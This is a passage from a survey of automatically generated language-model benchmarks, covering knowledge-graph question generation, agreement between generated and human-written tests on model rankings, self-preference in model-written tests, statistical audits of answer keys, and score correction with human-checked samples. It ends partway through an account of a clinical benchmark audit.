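| Rule | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
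|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 80% | 45% | 50% | 64% |
| Chain of two links | 81% | 40% | 35% | 56% |
| Negation | 19% | 19% | 23% | 21% |
| Exclusive types | 49% | 55% | 60% | 66% |
| Exclusive places | 19% | 24% | 16% | 13% |

A model passes a negation item if it rates one of two statements, such as "a golden retriever is a dog" and "a golden retriever is not a dog", above 50% and the other below. The models passed only about a fifth of the items. Faulty items cannot explain such low scores, because two people checked a sample and each accepted at least 88% of the items in it that had passed the automatic filter.

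More surprisingly, larger models were generally worse at implication and at chains. For implication, the average probability that Gemma gave to the specific word, such as "dog", rose from 0.53 in the smallest version to 0.70 in the largest, while the average for the broader word, such as "mammal", fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The largest version's averages therefore break the rule, which requires the broader word to be at least as probable as the specific one.

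People usually call a golden retriever a dog, so a model that predicts text well should give that word a high probability. The test may therefore measure how well the model predicts people's word choice as much as what it treats as true. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

The result for places is also sensitive to how one converts the probability of the next word into the probability that a statement is true. Gemma 3 12B passed 24% of the items with the main method, but 44% and 59% with two alternatives. The scores for negation stayed low with all three methods.

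### What the graph leaves out

This control covers only what the graph records. Crowd-written tests are better for common sense that the graph doesn't record, and for questions that depend on a whole situation instead of a few facts.

Richardson and Sabharwal reply that their method works with any source of structured knowledge, so a different graph can supply different facts. That helps with facts someone has recorded in a graph, but much everyday knowledge is too obvious for anyone to have recorded it.

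Researchers can also gain some control over meaning by modifying questions written by people. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) takes questions about facts, logic and images from six existing benchmarks and uses rules to produce matching versions with and without a negation. This keeps more of the original content than generating questions from a graph would. However, the rules work only on certain sentence structures, and the paper excludes questions in which it is unclear what the negation applies to. The remaining questions are probably simpler and more alike than the original ones.

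### When the wording lowers the score

A model may have learned a fact and still answer an odd question about it incorrectly. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore describe their scores without extra training as a lower bound on what the models had learned. To reduce the problem, they trained each model on a small number of generated questions to adapt it to the format, and checked that its performance on science questions had not dropped much.

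Training on a hundred examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on one group of two-hop questions from 59% to 77%. The model probably learned little about WordNet from so few examples, so some of its earlier errors probably came from unfamiliar wording rather than missing knowledge. After training on up to 3,000 examples, it scored between 81% and 89% on the four WordNet sets, 2 to 8 points below the crowd workers, and lost at most about 2 points on science questions. Accuracy still fell with more hops and closer distractors, so unfamiliar wording cannot fully explain those effects. Clues in the answer options may also account for part of the improvement.

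Conversely, systems trained on unnaturally worded questions can do worse when the wording is made more natural. In *Would You Ask it that Way?*, Linjordet and Balog (2022) asked crowd workers to rewrite 750 questions from three knowledge-graph question sets to sound more natural. "What is the government type of wallis and futuna?" became "What type of government does Wallis and Futuna have?" They then tested seven question-answering systems trained on the original style. One produced the correct database query for 17% of the original questions in its sample and 4% of the rewritten ones, a relative fall of 78%. The best system fell less, from 45% to 37%.

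In both studies, models did worse when the wording differed from that in their training data. Current chatbots were trained on far more varied text than any of these models, so unfamiliar wording probably affects them less, but neither study tested them.

### Questions nobody would ask

Few people need to know whether trousers are a commodity, so a model's accuracy on thousands of such questions could be a poor measure of how much it helps people with real problems.

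To support their choice of subjects, Richardson and Sabharwal cite a manual analysis of one set of science questions, in which about 20% of the sampled questions required a definition and 18% required knowing what type of thing something is. This is good evidence that the knowledge in their test is useful, but not that a model's score on the test predicts how well it will use that knowledge. They present generated tests as an inexpensive supplement to natural questions, not a replacement.

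Automatically generated questions seem well suited to finding out why a model fails, even when the questions are odd. If a model misses a science question about mammals, its makers cannot tell whether it lacked the fact, failed to combine two facts or was misled by a plausible wrong option. A set of generated questions can test these possibilities one at a time.

### How far rewriting narrows the gap

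In Linjordet and Balog's study, at least three crowd workers rated each question on its grammar, form and meaning, and on whether it could be answered and called for a factual answer. They could also suggest a better version. Other workers then voted on the original and up to three rewrites, and a rewrite won for 541 of the 750 questions.

Two of the three sets had already gone through a round of crowd rewriting when they were built, but the new workers still replaced 361 of those 500 questions. This may be partly because workers who start from a stilted sentence tend to fix its grammar and keep its structure. Linjordet and Balog also point out that the person who words such a question is usually not the one who wanted to know the answer.

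Rewriting a generated question can also remove the control over meaning that was the reason for generating it. One awkward question asked which past members of the group Labelle also sang a certain song. The workers preferred "What song is Patti LaBelle famous for?", which reads much better but has a different answer. If the answer key isn't updated, a model that answers the new question correctly gets no credit.

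The exercise cost about $1,000 in total, or $1.33 per question, so rewriting every item by hand would cancel most of the savings from using a generator. A language model can rewrite them for far less, but its wording also needs checking, as the ambiguous questions in FACT-BENCH showed.

The safest approach is probably to rewrite a random sample of questions and keep both versions. Once someone has checked that the answer key still fits, any difference in a model's score between the two versions comes from the wording. If the difference is small, the test's makers can leave the other questions as they are. Even perfect wording would not make the test as varied as a crowd-written one, though, because its questions would still cover only what the graph contains.

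## Do automatic and human-written tests rank models the same way?

A test full of odd questions can still be useful for comparing models if it ranks them in the same order as a human-written test. Researchers check this by giving the same models both tests and measuring how well the results agree. The two kinds of test usually agree on which models are strong and which are weak, but much less on the order of models with similar scores. Most of this evidence comes from questions that language models wrote, and very little from questions generated from a graph with templates.

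### Measuring agreement

A score correlation, usually Pearson's, compares the models' accuracies on the two tests. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. It is also 1 if every model scores exactly ten points higher on the generated test.

A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order of the models. Spearman's version is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks. Kendall's version, written τ, counts pairs of models:

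τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of pairs of models in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. If τ is 0.8, the two tests rank one pair in ten in opposite orders.

The same result can look strong on one measure of agreement and mediocre on another. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* and found that a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.6 typically went with a score correlation of about 0.73.

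A high rank correlation is easy to get when the models differ greatly in strength. Suppose two tests rank ten models identically, except that one reverses the top three. Spearman's correlation is still 0.95 and Kendall's is 0.87, but anyone who picks the top model from the test with the wrong order will get the third best.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. However, Sonnet came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where several models had nearly equal scores. Larger tests rank models more alike, but *STRABLE* (2026) proves that as two tests grow, their remaining disagreement shrinks at a rate that depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

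Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less on how to rank models with adjacent ranks than on how to rank randomly chosen models, and that they almost never agreed on the top three. Results from a handful of models were also unstable. For one pair of benchmarks, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared. The researchers recommend using at least ten models.

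Established benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. Among seven popular ones, τ ranged from 0.36 to 0.87, so a correlation close to 1 would be an unreasonable standard for a generated test.

### Two sets of questions about the same passages

Majurski and Matuszek compared human-written and model-written questions about the same material. They took 12 datasets of human-written questions about text passages and drew 100 passages from each. A language model listed the topics in each passage that would make good questions, then wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. They did this with 13 models, from small open models to GPT-4.1, and also combined the questions from five of them into one test.

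The human-written test was partly a model's work too. Its questions had to be edited so that models could answer them without the passage. For example, Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, reworded "What day was the game played on?" to name Super Bowl 50 and the stadium. It also wrote wrong answer options, since most of the datasets had none. Only one of the 12 datasets was used unchanged.

The combined test had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human questions and a score correlation of 0.74. Majurski and Matuszek calculated the rank correlation after averaging each model's results over all the datasets, which removes much of the noise. For the score correlation, they treated each model's result on each dataset as a separate point. The higher rank correlation therefore doesn't mean that the tests agreed better on ranks than on scores.

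The results also depended on which model wrote the questions and whether they were multiple choice.

| Question writer | Score correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
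| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Majurski and Matuszek say their findings are the same for both formats, but the drop from 0.91 to 0.61 is large. The 0.91 also comes from models that are easy to rank because they differ greatly in strength.

The test GPT-4.1 mini wrote failed because its questions were too easy. They were so detailed that every model scored close to 100%, and the scores differed too little to rank the models. Longer questions tended to be easier in general, perhaps because the extra detail contains clues to the answer.

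In multiple choice, Llama 4 Maverick's questions agreed best with the human-written ones, which Maverick had also reworded. Shared wording may have increased the agreement, although rewording the human-written questions with two other models made little difference to the results.

In a further experiment that avoided this problem, Majurski and Matuszek had a model write questions from free textbooks in six subjects and compared the results with those on the matching parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style test MMLU. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the score correlation 0.78, even though the textbooks and MMLU-Pro cover different topics within each subject. That is good agreement for a broad comparison, but they say their method is not yet suitable for testing the strongest models.

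### The ranking can depend on what differs between systems

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model write an answer from what they find. It used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega. Each had about 100 human-written questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from the same documents.

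They first kept the language model fixed and varied the search. One system gave the model a single passage, one gave it up to five, and two gave it up to ten. One of those last two included passages even if they matched the question poorly. The four systems ranked similarly on the human and synthetic questions by most measures. The average τ was 0.84 when they scored answers by one measure of shared wording and 0.67 when they scored them by similarity of meaning.

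They then kept the search fixed and compared five language models. This time the rankings often disagreed. For some combinations of dataset and measure, τ was negative, meaning the synthetic test put more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the human and synthetic questions were too different. GPT-4o's questions tended to be specific and technical, while real users' were broad or vague. In one dataset, a human question was how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer has changed over the years. A synthetic question from the same dataset was which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. SQuAD showed the opposite pattern, since a few words could answer the human questions but the synthetic ones needed a summary.

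A vague question lets models answer in more varied styles, which may be why the mismatch mattered more when the language model varied. GPT-4o was also one of the five models, and the questions it wrote may have suited its own style. The different reference answers can't fully explain the disagreement, because the rankings also differed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

The synthetic questions were also easier. The best-matching passage was usually enough to answer them, whereas the system that received only one passage did clearly worse on most of the human sets. Even in the first experiment, the average τ was only 0.08 on a measure of whether the search put useful passages first.

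Both experiments were small. Four systems make only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. The search settings were probably also easy to rank, since systems that received more text generally did better. The human standard was imperfect too, because experts produced the reference answers in the two company datasets by editing a chatbot's answers.

### Valid questions can still be too easy

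In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tried to reproduce two crowd-written reading tests with GPT-4 Turbo: DROP, which involves arithmetic, and CondaQA, which tests whether models understand negation. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. An edited version says that the guitar burned too, which changes the answer.

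The instructions written for crowd workers worked badly for the model, so the researchers had to redesign them over several rounds. After that, 73% of the model's questions for CondaQA and 89% of those for DROP followed the original guidelines. Researchers who compared the model's edits with the human ones generally preferred the model's.

But the model's versions were easier, and they ranked the tested models differently from the human edits. The difference was greatest when a tested model got credit only for answering every version of a question correctly, which resembles scoring a whole semantic cluster. Gill and colleagues think the researchers preferred the model's edits because they were simple, and simple edits follow guidelines more closely. An audit of only the questions' validity would have missed the differences in difficulty and ranking.

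### Which models write good tests?

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared language models as test designers in *BenchBench*. They summarised the topics and terms of four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's beliefs. Six models then each wrote about 300 questions for each of nine versions of these subjects, some in Chinese and some involving images. Ten models answered the questions. Automatic checks removed questions that were ambiguous, badly formed or had the wrong answer marked as correct, which left 14,893 of 16,669.

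Zheng and colleagues also measured each item's discrimination, which is the correlation between getting that item right and doing well on the rest of the test. Items with high discrimination separate strong models from weak ones well.

| Designer | Items removed | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.21 |
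| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.19 |

Designers with more invalid items tended to have lower discrimination on their remaining items (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many questions look hard only because they are faulty. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on six designers and weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

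Models' ability to answer questions was only moderately related to their ability to write them (rank correlation 0.37), and there were too few models to be sure of this. The best question writer also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but wrote the most discriminating questions for the Chinese computer science test.

The generated tests also preserved a reference ranking of the models much better in some subjects than in others. That ranking could come from either the original benchmark or the combined results of the generated tests, so this is weaker evidence about agreement with human questions than the studies above.

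BenchBench found that models did not consistently do better on questions written by a model from the same developer. On the English computer science test, which had questions from eight models, OpenAI's models did 2.6 points better on questions from OpenAI models than on the others. Alibaba's Qwen models did 3.1 points worse on questions from their own developer's models, and Anthropic's Claude models did 9.1 points worse.

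Some designers wrote harder questions. On items with an objective answer, the models as a group scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's questions than on the other designers' questions on average, which is enough to explain Qwen's result. They scored about 3 points lower on Claude's questions, which explains perhaps a third of Claude's gap. Claude therefore seems to have been unusually bad at answering its own questions, at least on this test.

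### Do models score better on questions they wrote?

Other studies have found a clearer advantage for models on tests they wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and each other's. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. On average, this ratio was higher on the model's own test than on a human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, a model would gain about six points in mathematics from having written the test.

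They separated three causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Share in mathematics | Share in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | The model supplied the keys for human questions | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | Another model reworded and answered the model's questions | 18% | 11% |
| Style | The model reworded human questions | 15% | 9% |

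Most of the advantage came from the answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key will often make the same mistake when taking the test and get a point for it. A larger test won't remove this advantage.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the advantage by having the models share topics, reword each other's questions and check each other's answer keys, and then by mixing questions from several models. Across their experiments, the average advantage fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from mixing, which can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

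The same experiments give a reason to be cautious about high correlations. Without any of these corrections, scores on tests generated by BenchMaker had an average correlation of 0.68 with scores on the human-written MMLU-Pro. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BenchMaker, had reported a correlation of 0.967 with MMLU-Pro, using 12 models. The 0.68 figure is an average over many combinations of question writers and reference models, so it is probably a better guide to what a new user would get.

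The rankings can also differ because of problems with the human-written tests. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the model-written tests, and the researchers traced this to contamination, which had inflated those models' scores on the human-written tests.

A model's advantage on a test it wrote can grow if it also scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts for a translation test, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, this rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model came first on its own test.

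The models wrote repetitive texts in these languages, and each seems to have translated its own patterns more easily. The effect may be smaller in languages such as English, where the models write more varied text. Multiple-choice tests also avoid the marking problem, since a program can check the answers against a key.

### What about questions from a graph?

Unlike all of these, a test like WordNetQA doesn't use a language model to determine the correct answers, so no model scores higher because its own mistakes are in the answer key. But the wording is stiffer.

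In FACT-BENCH, Claude worded the questions naturally, but the answers came from Wikidata, a knowledge graph. If the results from *Silencer* carry over, taking the answers from Wikidata removes the largest source of a model's advantage on its own test. That leaves mainly style, which was worth about one point or less in the example above.

Few studies seem to directly compare graph-generated and crowd-written tests of the same skill. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is one of the closest, though its program-made tests came from ordinary text instead of graphs. It compared 20 ways of building question-answering models, all from 2016 to 2020, on 32 benchmarks, including cloze tests, in which a program removes a word or name from a text and the model has to supply it.

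The cloze tests ranked the 20 methods much as SQuAD did, with τ between 0.79 and 0.88. Five other human-made tests agreed with SQuAD about as well, with τ between 0.77 and 0.94. Rankings on bAbI, a set of program-generated short stories and questions about a simulated world, agreed poorly with SQuAD's. Liu and colleagues conclude that a program-made test gives a similar ranking only if it requires abilities that also help on the human-made tests, such as recognising a paraphrase.

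They trained each method separately on each benchmark before testing it, whereas current chatbots are usually tested without such training. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports that a more recent automatic test, ArxivRollBench, had a rank correlation of at most 0.70 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. But the two measure such different things that a higher correlation would have been surprising.

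The choice of skill matters especially for graph tests. Li's results suggest that newer models can be better at reasoning without being better at recalling obscure facts, so a Wikidata test and a crowd-written reasoning test could rank the same models differently and each be accurate for the skill it measures. To find out whether the method of writing questions changes the ranking, researchers would need to test at least ten models of similar strength on crowd-written and generated questions about the same facts.

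## Can a small human-checked sample correct a large automatic test?

Comparing a generated test with a human-written one requires a second test and at least ten models. Having people check part of the generated test is much cheaper. Their checks can be used to estimate how many answer keys are wrong and to correct a model's score without anyone reading the remaining items.

### How many checks does an audit need?

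The simplest option is an audit sample. Zeng and colleagues checked 100 of their triples and found 96 correct, which leaves a lot of doubt about the rest. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that doubt. If a share *p* of *n* checked items is correct, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 96 out of 100, the interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%.

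The Wald interval, which many textbooks teach, is simpler: *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives 92.2% to 99.8%, which is too optimistic. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that it shrinks to zero width if every checked item is correct, which would wrongly imply that the whole test is correct. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends exact intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of errors. The exact interval here is 90.1% to 98.9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares several interval formulas and finds all but Wald's reasonable.

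The next table shows how the Wilson interval narrows as more items are checked, if 96% of them are correct at every sample size. The cost is based on five crowd answers per item at the 2022 price of 40 cents each.

| Items checked | Errors found | 95% interval for correct items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 90.2–98.4% | $200 |
| 400 | 16 | 93.6–97.5% | $800 |
| 1,500 | 60 | 94.9–96.9% | $3,000 |
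| 6,000 | 240 | 95.5–96.5% | $12,000 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many human checks. The size of the test hardly matters, so 1,500 checks give about as precise an estimate for 300,000 items as for 30,000.

To say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of keys are wrong, the makers need to check about 300 keys and find no errors. Even if only 0.5% of the keys are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time, and the makers will have to check more.

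Makers who only need to decide whether a test is good enough can check fewer items. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which inspectors accept or reject a whole batch based on a sample. In the most efficient version, they check items one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. For a set of labelled film reviews with 2% errors, this took an average of 155 checks under the looser of two standards. Estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points would have taken 260 to 501 checks, depending on the rate expected beforehand. However, acceptance sampling doesn't produce a precise error rate.

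Both methods assume that errors are independent, but errors in generated tests come in clusters. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes knowledge-graph audits in which people deliberately check several triples about the same subject, because someone who has looked up one fact about a composer can check others quickly. However, each of these checks is less informative. If errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, checking five items in each of 20 clusters gives about as much information as 33 independent checks.

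An error rate from a small audit is also a poor basis for correcting scores. Suppose a model scores 80% on a generated test and matches 5% of the wrong answer keys. If 4% of the keys are wrong, its true accuracy is about 83%. But if that 4% comes from checking 100 keys, the actual error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%, which puts the model's accuracy between 81% and 88%.

### Keeping only the items that people get right

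Richardson and Sabharwal made their gold-standard test sets by removing the questions that crowd workers got wrong. They did this for questions about broader and narrower types but not for those about definitions and synonyms, which allows a rough comparison of filtered and unfiltered questions. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on the generated questions.

| Subject of the questions | Unfiltered development set | Test set | Test set filtered? |
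|---|---|---|---|
| Broader types | 78% | 88% | Yes |
| Narrower types | 81% | 89% | Yes |
| Definitions | 89% | 89% | No |
| Synonyms | 81% | 81% | No |

RoBERTa scored 8 to 10 points higher on the filtered test sets than on the development sets, but no higher on the unfiltered test sets. If the development and test questions were equally hard before filtering, the filter must have removed at least 11% of the test questions about broader types, and more if RoBERTa would have answered any of the removed questions correctly.

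Some of those questions were probably hard rather than faulty. Suppose a sample of 2,000 contains 100 faulty items, 200 hard but valid ones and 1,700 easy ones. If most workers miss 80% of the faulty items, 40% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones, the filter removes 80 faulty items and 114 valid ones. The share of faulty items falls from 5% to about 1%, but the sample also loses 80 of its 200 hard items.

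Those hard items are often the ones that separate the best models. A test that keeps only items that untrained workers can answer also cannot show that a model knows more than they do. Having an expert review the rejected items would avoid both problems.

### Correcting the score instead of the items

A third approach keeps every item and corrects the model's score. It needs two scores for each checked item. The automatic score is 1 if the model's answer matches the unchecked key and 0 if it doesn't. The true score is 1 if a person confirms that the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Prediction-powered inference combines them like this:

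corrected score = average automatic score on the unchecked items + average of (true score − automatic score) on the checked items

Suppose a test has 50,000 unchecked items and people check another 500, chosen at random. The model's automatic score on the unchecked items is 76%. Among the checked items, the answer key marks 25 right answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as right. The automatic score on those 500 is therefore too low by 20 items, or 4 percentage points. Adding 4 points to 76% gives a corrected score of 80%.

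The makers can also weaken the correction by taking a weighted average of the corrected score and the true score on the checked items alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is still right on average for any fixed weight, even if the automatic scores are biased. With the best weight, it is also at least as precise as the score from the checked items alone.

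If the model answered 405 of the 500 checked items correctly, the best weight on the corrected score is about 0.76.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 unchecked items only | 76.0% | 0.2 points, plus a bias of about −4 |
| 500 checked items only | 81.0% | 1.8 points |
| Full correction | 80.0% | 1.1 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 80.2% | 1.0 point |

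With the best weight, the 500 checks are as useful as about 1,500 would be without the automatic scores. If the unchecked items are very numerous, the gain is

gain = 1 / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the automatic and true scores. In this example *r* is 0.83 and the gain is just over 3. A correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of only 1.33, and even an unlimited number of unchecked items can't raise it.

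Automatic scores for chatbot replies can add little to a human-checked sample. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between two chatbots' replies 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. At that correlation, an estimate from 500 human judgements plus the automatic scores would be about as precise as one from 517 human judgements alone, a gain of about 3%.

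In a multiple-choice test, people need to check the answer key of each sampled item only once to correct the scores of all models. Each model gets its own correction, so a model that has memorised wrong keys loses its advantage on average.

### The twofold limit

The gain of 3 in the example depends on the model being fairly weak. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when one language model judges another, *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge's scores agree with the true ones at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. The gain is then at most 2, so 500 human checks are worth at most 1,000. This limit applies to every method that is right on average and checks a simple random sample, however many automatic scores it uses.

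The next table shows why strong models are a problem. In every row, the key marks right answers as wrong on 3% of all items and wrong answers as right on 1%, so the automatic score is correct for 96%.

| Model's true accuracy | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.92 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 97% | 0.50 | 1.3 |

For the model with 97% accuracy, the key marks 5% of its answers as wrong, but three fifths of those are right. A "wrong" mark is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, so people have to check nearly as many items as they would without the automatic scores.

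Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on real tests. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, it stayed below 2 with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when some of the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no, but it stayed below 2 when the model being tested was stronger than the judge.

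They also show that high agreement can still leave two models ranked in the wrong order. If the automatic and true scores agree on 95% of items, a model's automatic average can be 5 points too high or too low. Since one model could gain 5 points while the other loses 5, the ranking is sure to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points. To be sure of ranking two models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both.

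Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU correctly, but using its answers as the key greatly changed the ranking of the ten best models. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking can even reverse completely. Suppose several models take a test of yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question that the judge (the model supplying the key) does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Those extra correct answers are marked wrong because they differ from the judge's, so the best model gets the lowest score.

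Agreement can be high even when there is no correlation. If a model is right 95% of the time and a faulty key marks a random 5% of its answers as wrong, the automatic score is correct for 90.5% of items, but it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Do keys from a knowledge graph escape the limit?

The limit depends on how many mistakes the source of the automatic scores makes compared with the tested model. A language model used as a judge probably lacks many of the same obscure facts as the model it judges, but a knowledge graph can contain a little-known composer's birthplace even if no model has learned it. If a model answers 40% of such questions correctly and the automatic scores are right for 96% of them, the gain is about 6, as in the table above. In Dorner and colleagues' analysis, the upper limit on the gain rises to 2/ε if the source makes ε times as many mistakes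 as the model.

So the limit need not apply to keys from a knowledge graph when models do not know the facts. But Dorner and colleagues did not test such keys, and the advantage may be smaller in practice. The 96% figure depends on Wikidata being as reliable on obscure subjects as on ordinary ones. Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong keys, as happened in Li's test before its audit. People also need to check the answers against sources other than Wikidata, because anyone who looks up Roku's headquarters there will confirm the old address.

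The limit applies again to well-known facts. If a model gets 97% of questions about famous people right, a graph that is right on 96% is less accurate than the model. Likewise, Dorner and colleagues point out that if a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model, the crowd's labels are worth little compared with fully reliable ones.

### Choosing a better random sample

Automatic scores can also help choose which items people check. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted items into ten groups by automatic score and checked the same share of each group. They then averaged the human results, weighting each group by its size. This prevents a sample from containing too many easy items by chance.

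The experiments used three sets of human preferences between replies and 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. On the preference sets, sampling without the groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. With the groups in use, even the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping and correction mostly use the same information, so a team that already uses groups gains little from adding the correction.

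A less cautious method is to check more items in the groups where the automatic judge seems uncertain. For one of the 19 systems, this halved the error because it moved checks away from groups where people would have found no variation. For another, it raised the error by 72%. The judge had rated answers in the top group as almost certainly supported by their evidence, so the method assigned that group only 5 checks instead of 25, but people had found support for only 77% of its answers.

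Reducing the error in each system's score did not always help identify the best system. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with equal shares from each group and using a more complicated method only if it is shown to help.

### Sending people to suspicious items

Random checks estimate the error rate well but find few of the errors. If 4% of answer keys are wrong, people must read 25 items on average to find one. Software that flags suspicious items can greatly increase the number of errors people find per item read.

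Land and Bikel did this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats the chance that a model's answer matches the key as a function of the model's ability θ:

chance of a match = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor *c* allows for guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely able model matches the answer key. For a sound item, *d* should be close to 1.

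Land and Bikel estimated the ability of 114 models, then fitted the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models choose the answer in the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. This method flagged 874 of the roughly 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. A strong language model judged 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others.

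A much simpler method did nearly as well. It ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, and left out matters of opinion. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 95% for the full method. The full method also needs many models. Among its top 100 items, the share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules. Some benchmarks take a good reply, have a model insert a mistake into a copy, and label the original as better. RM-Bench does this but also varies the style, so a terse reply can be labelled better than a detailed one with a small error. The method flagged 32% of the items it analysed in RM-Bench's hardest chat section. In another section, two replies to a geometry question both give the correct angle, 37°, and differ only in layout, yet one is labelled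 wrong. By contrast, the method flagged fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, whose keys are the original answers to the problems.

Templates are mechanical rules too, so the same method could help find bad ones. If strong models give answers that differ from the key on many questions from a single template, the template is probably at fault. This pattern isn't proof, because it can also appear when the key is correct. On a hard item, weak models may guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

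### A medical test and two tests of logic

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used models to decide which items doctors should see. They examined MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads notes about a patient and calculates a medical score, such as a risk of stroke. To make the original keys, GPT-4 had extracted the facts from the notes and a program had done the arithmetic. The audit had three steps:

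1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, reviewed each of the 1,047 test items five times. At least four of the five reviews found an error in 279 keys (27%).
2. Gemini then calculated each answer again without seeing the original key. It gave consistent answers for 887 items. On 286 of these, it either disagreed with the original by more than 5% or found that nobody could calculate the score from the notes.
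3. Three doctors calculated the answers to 50 of the items with the largest disagreements, without seeing either key. Each item went to one doctor.

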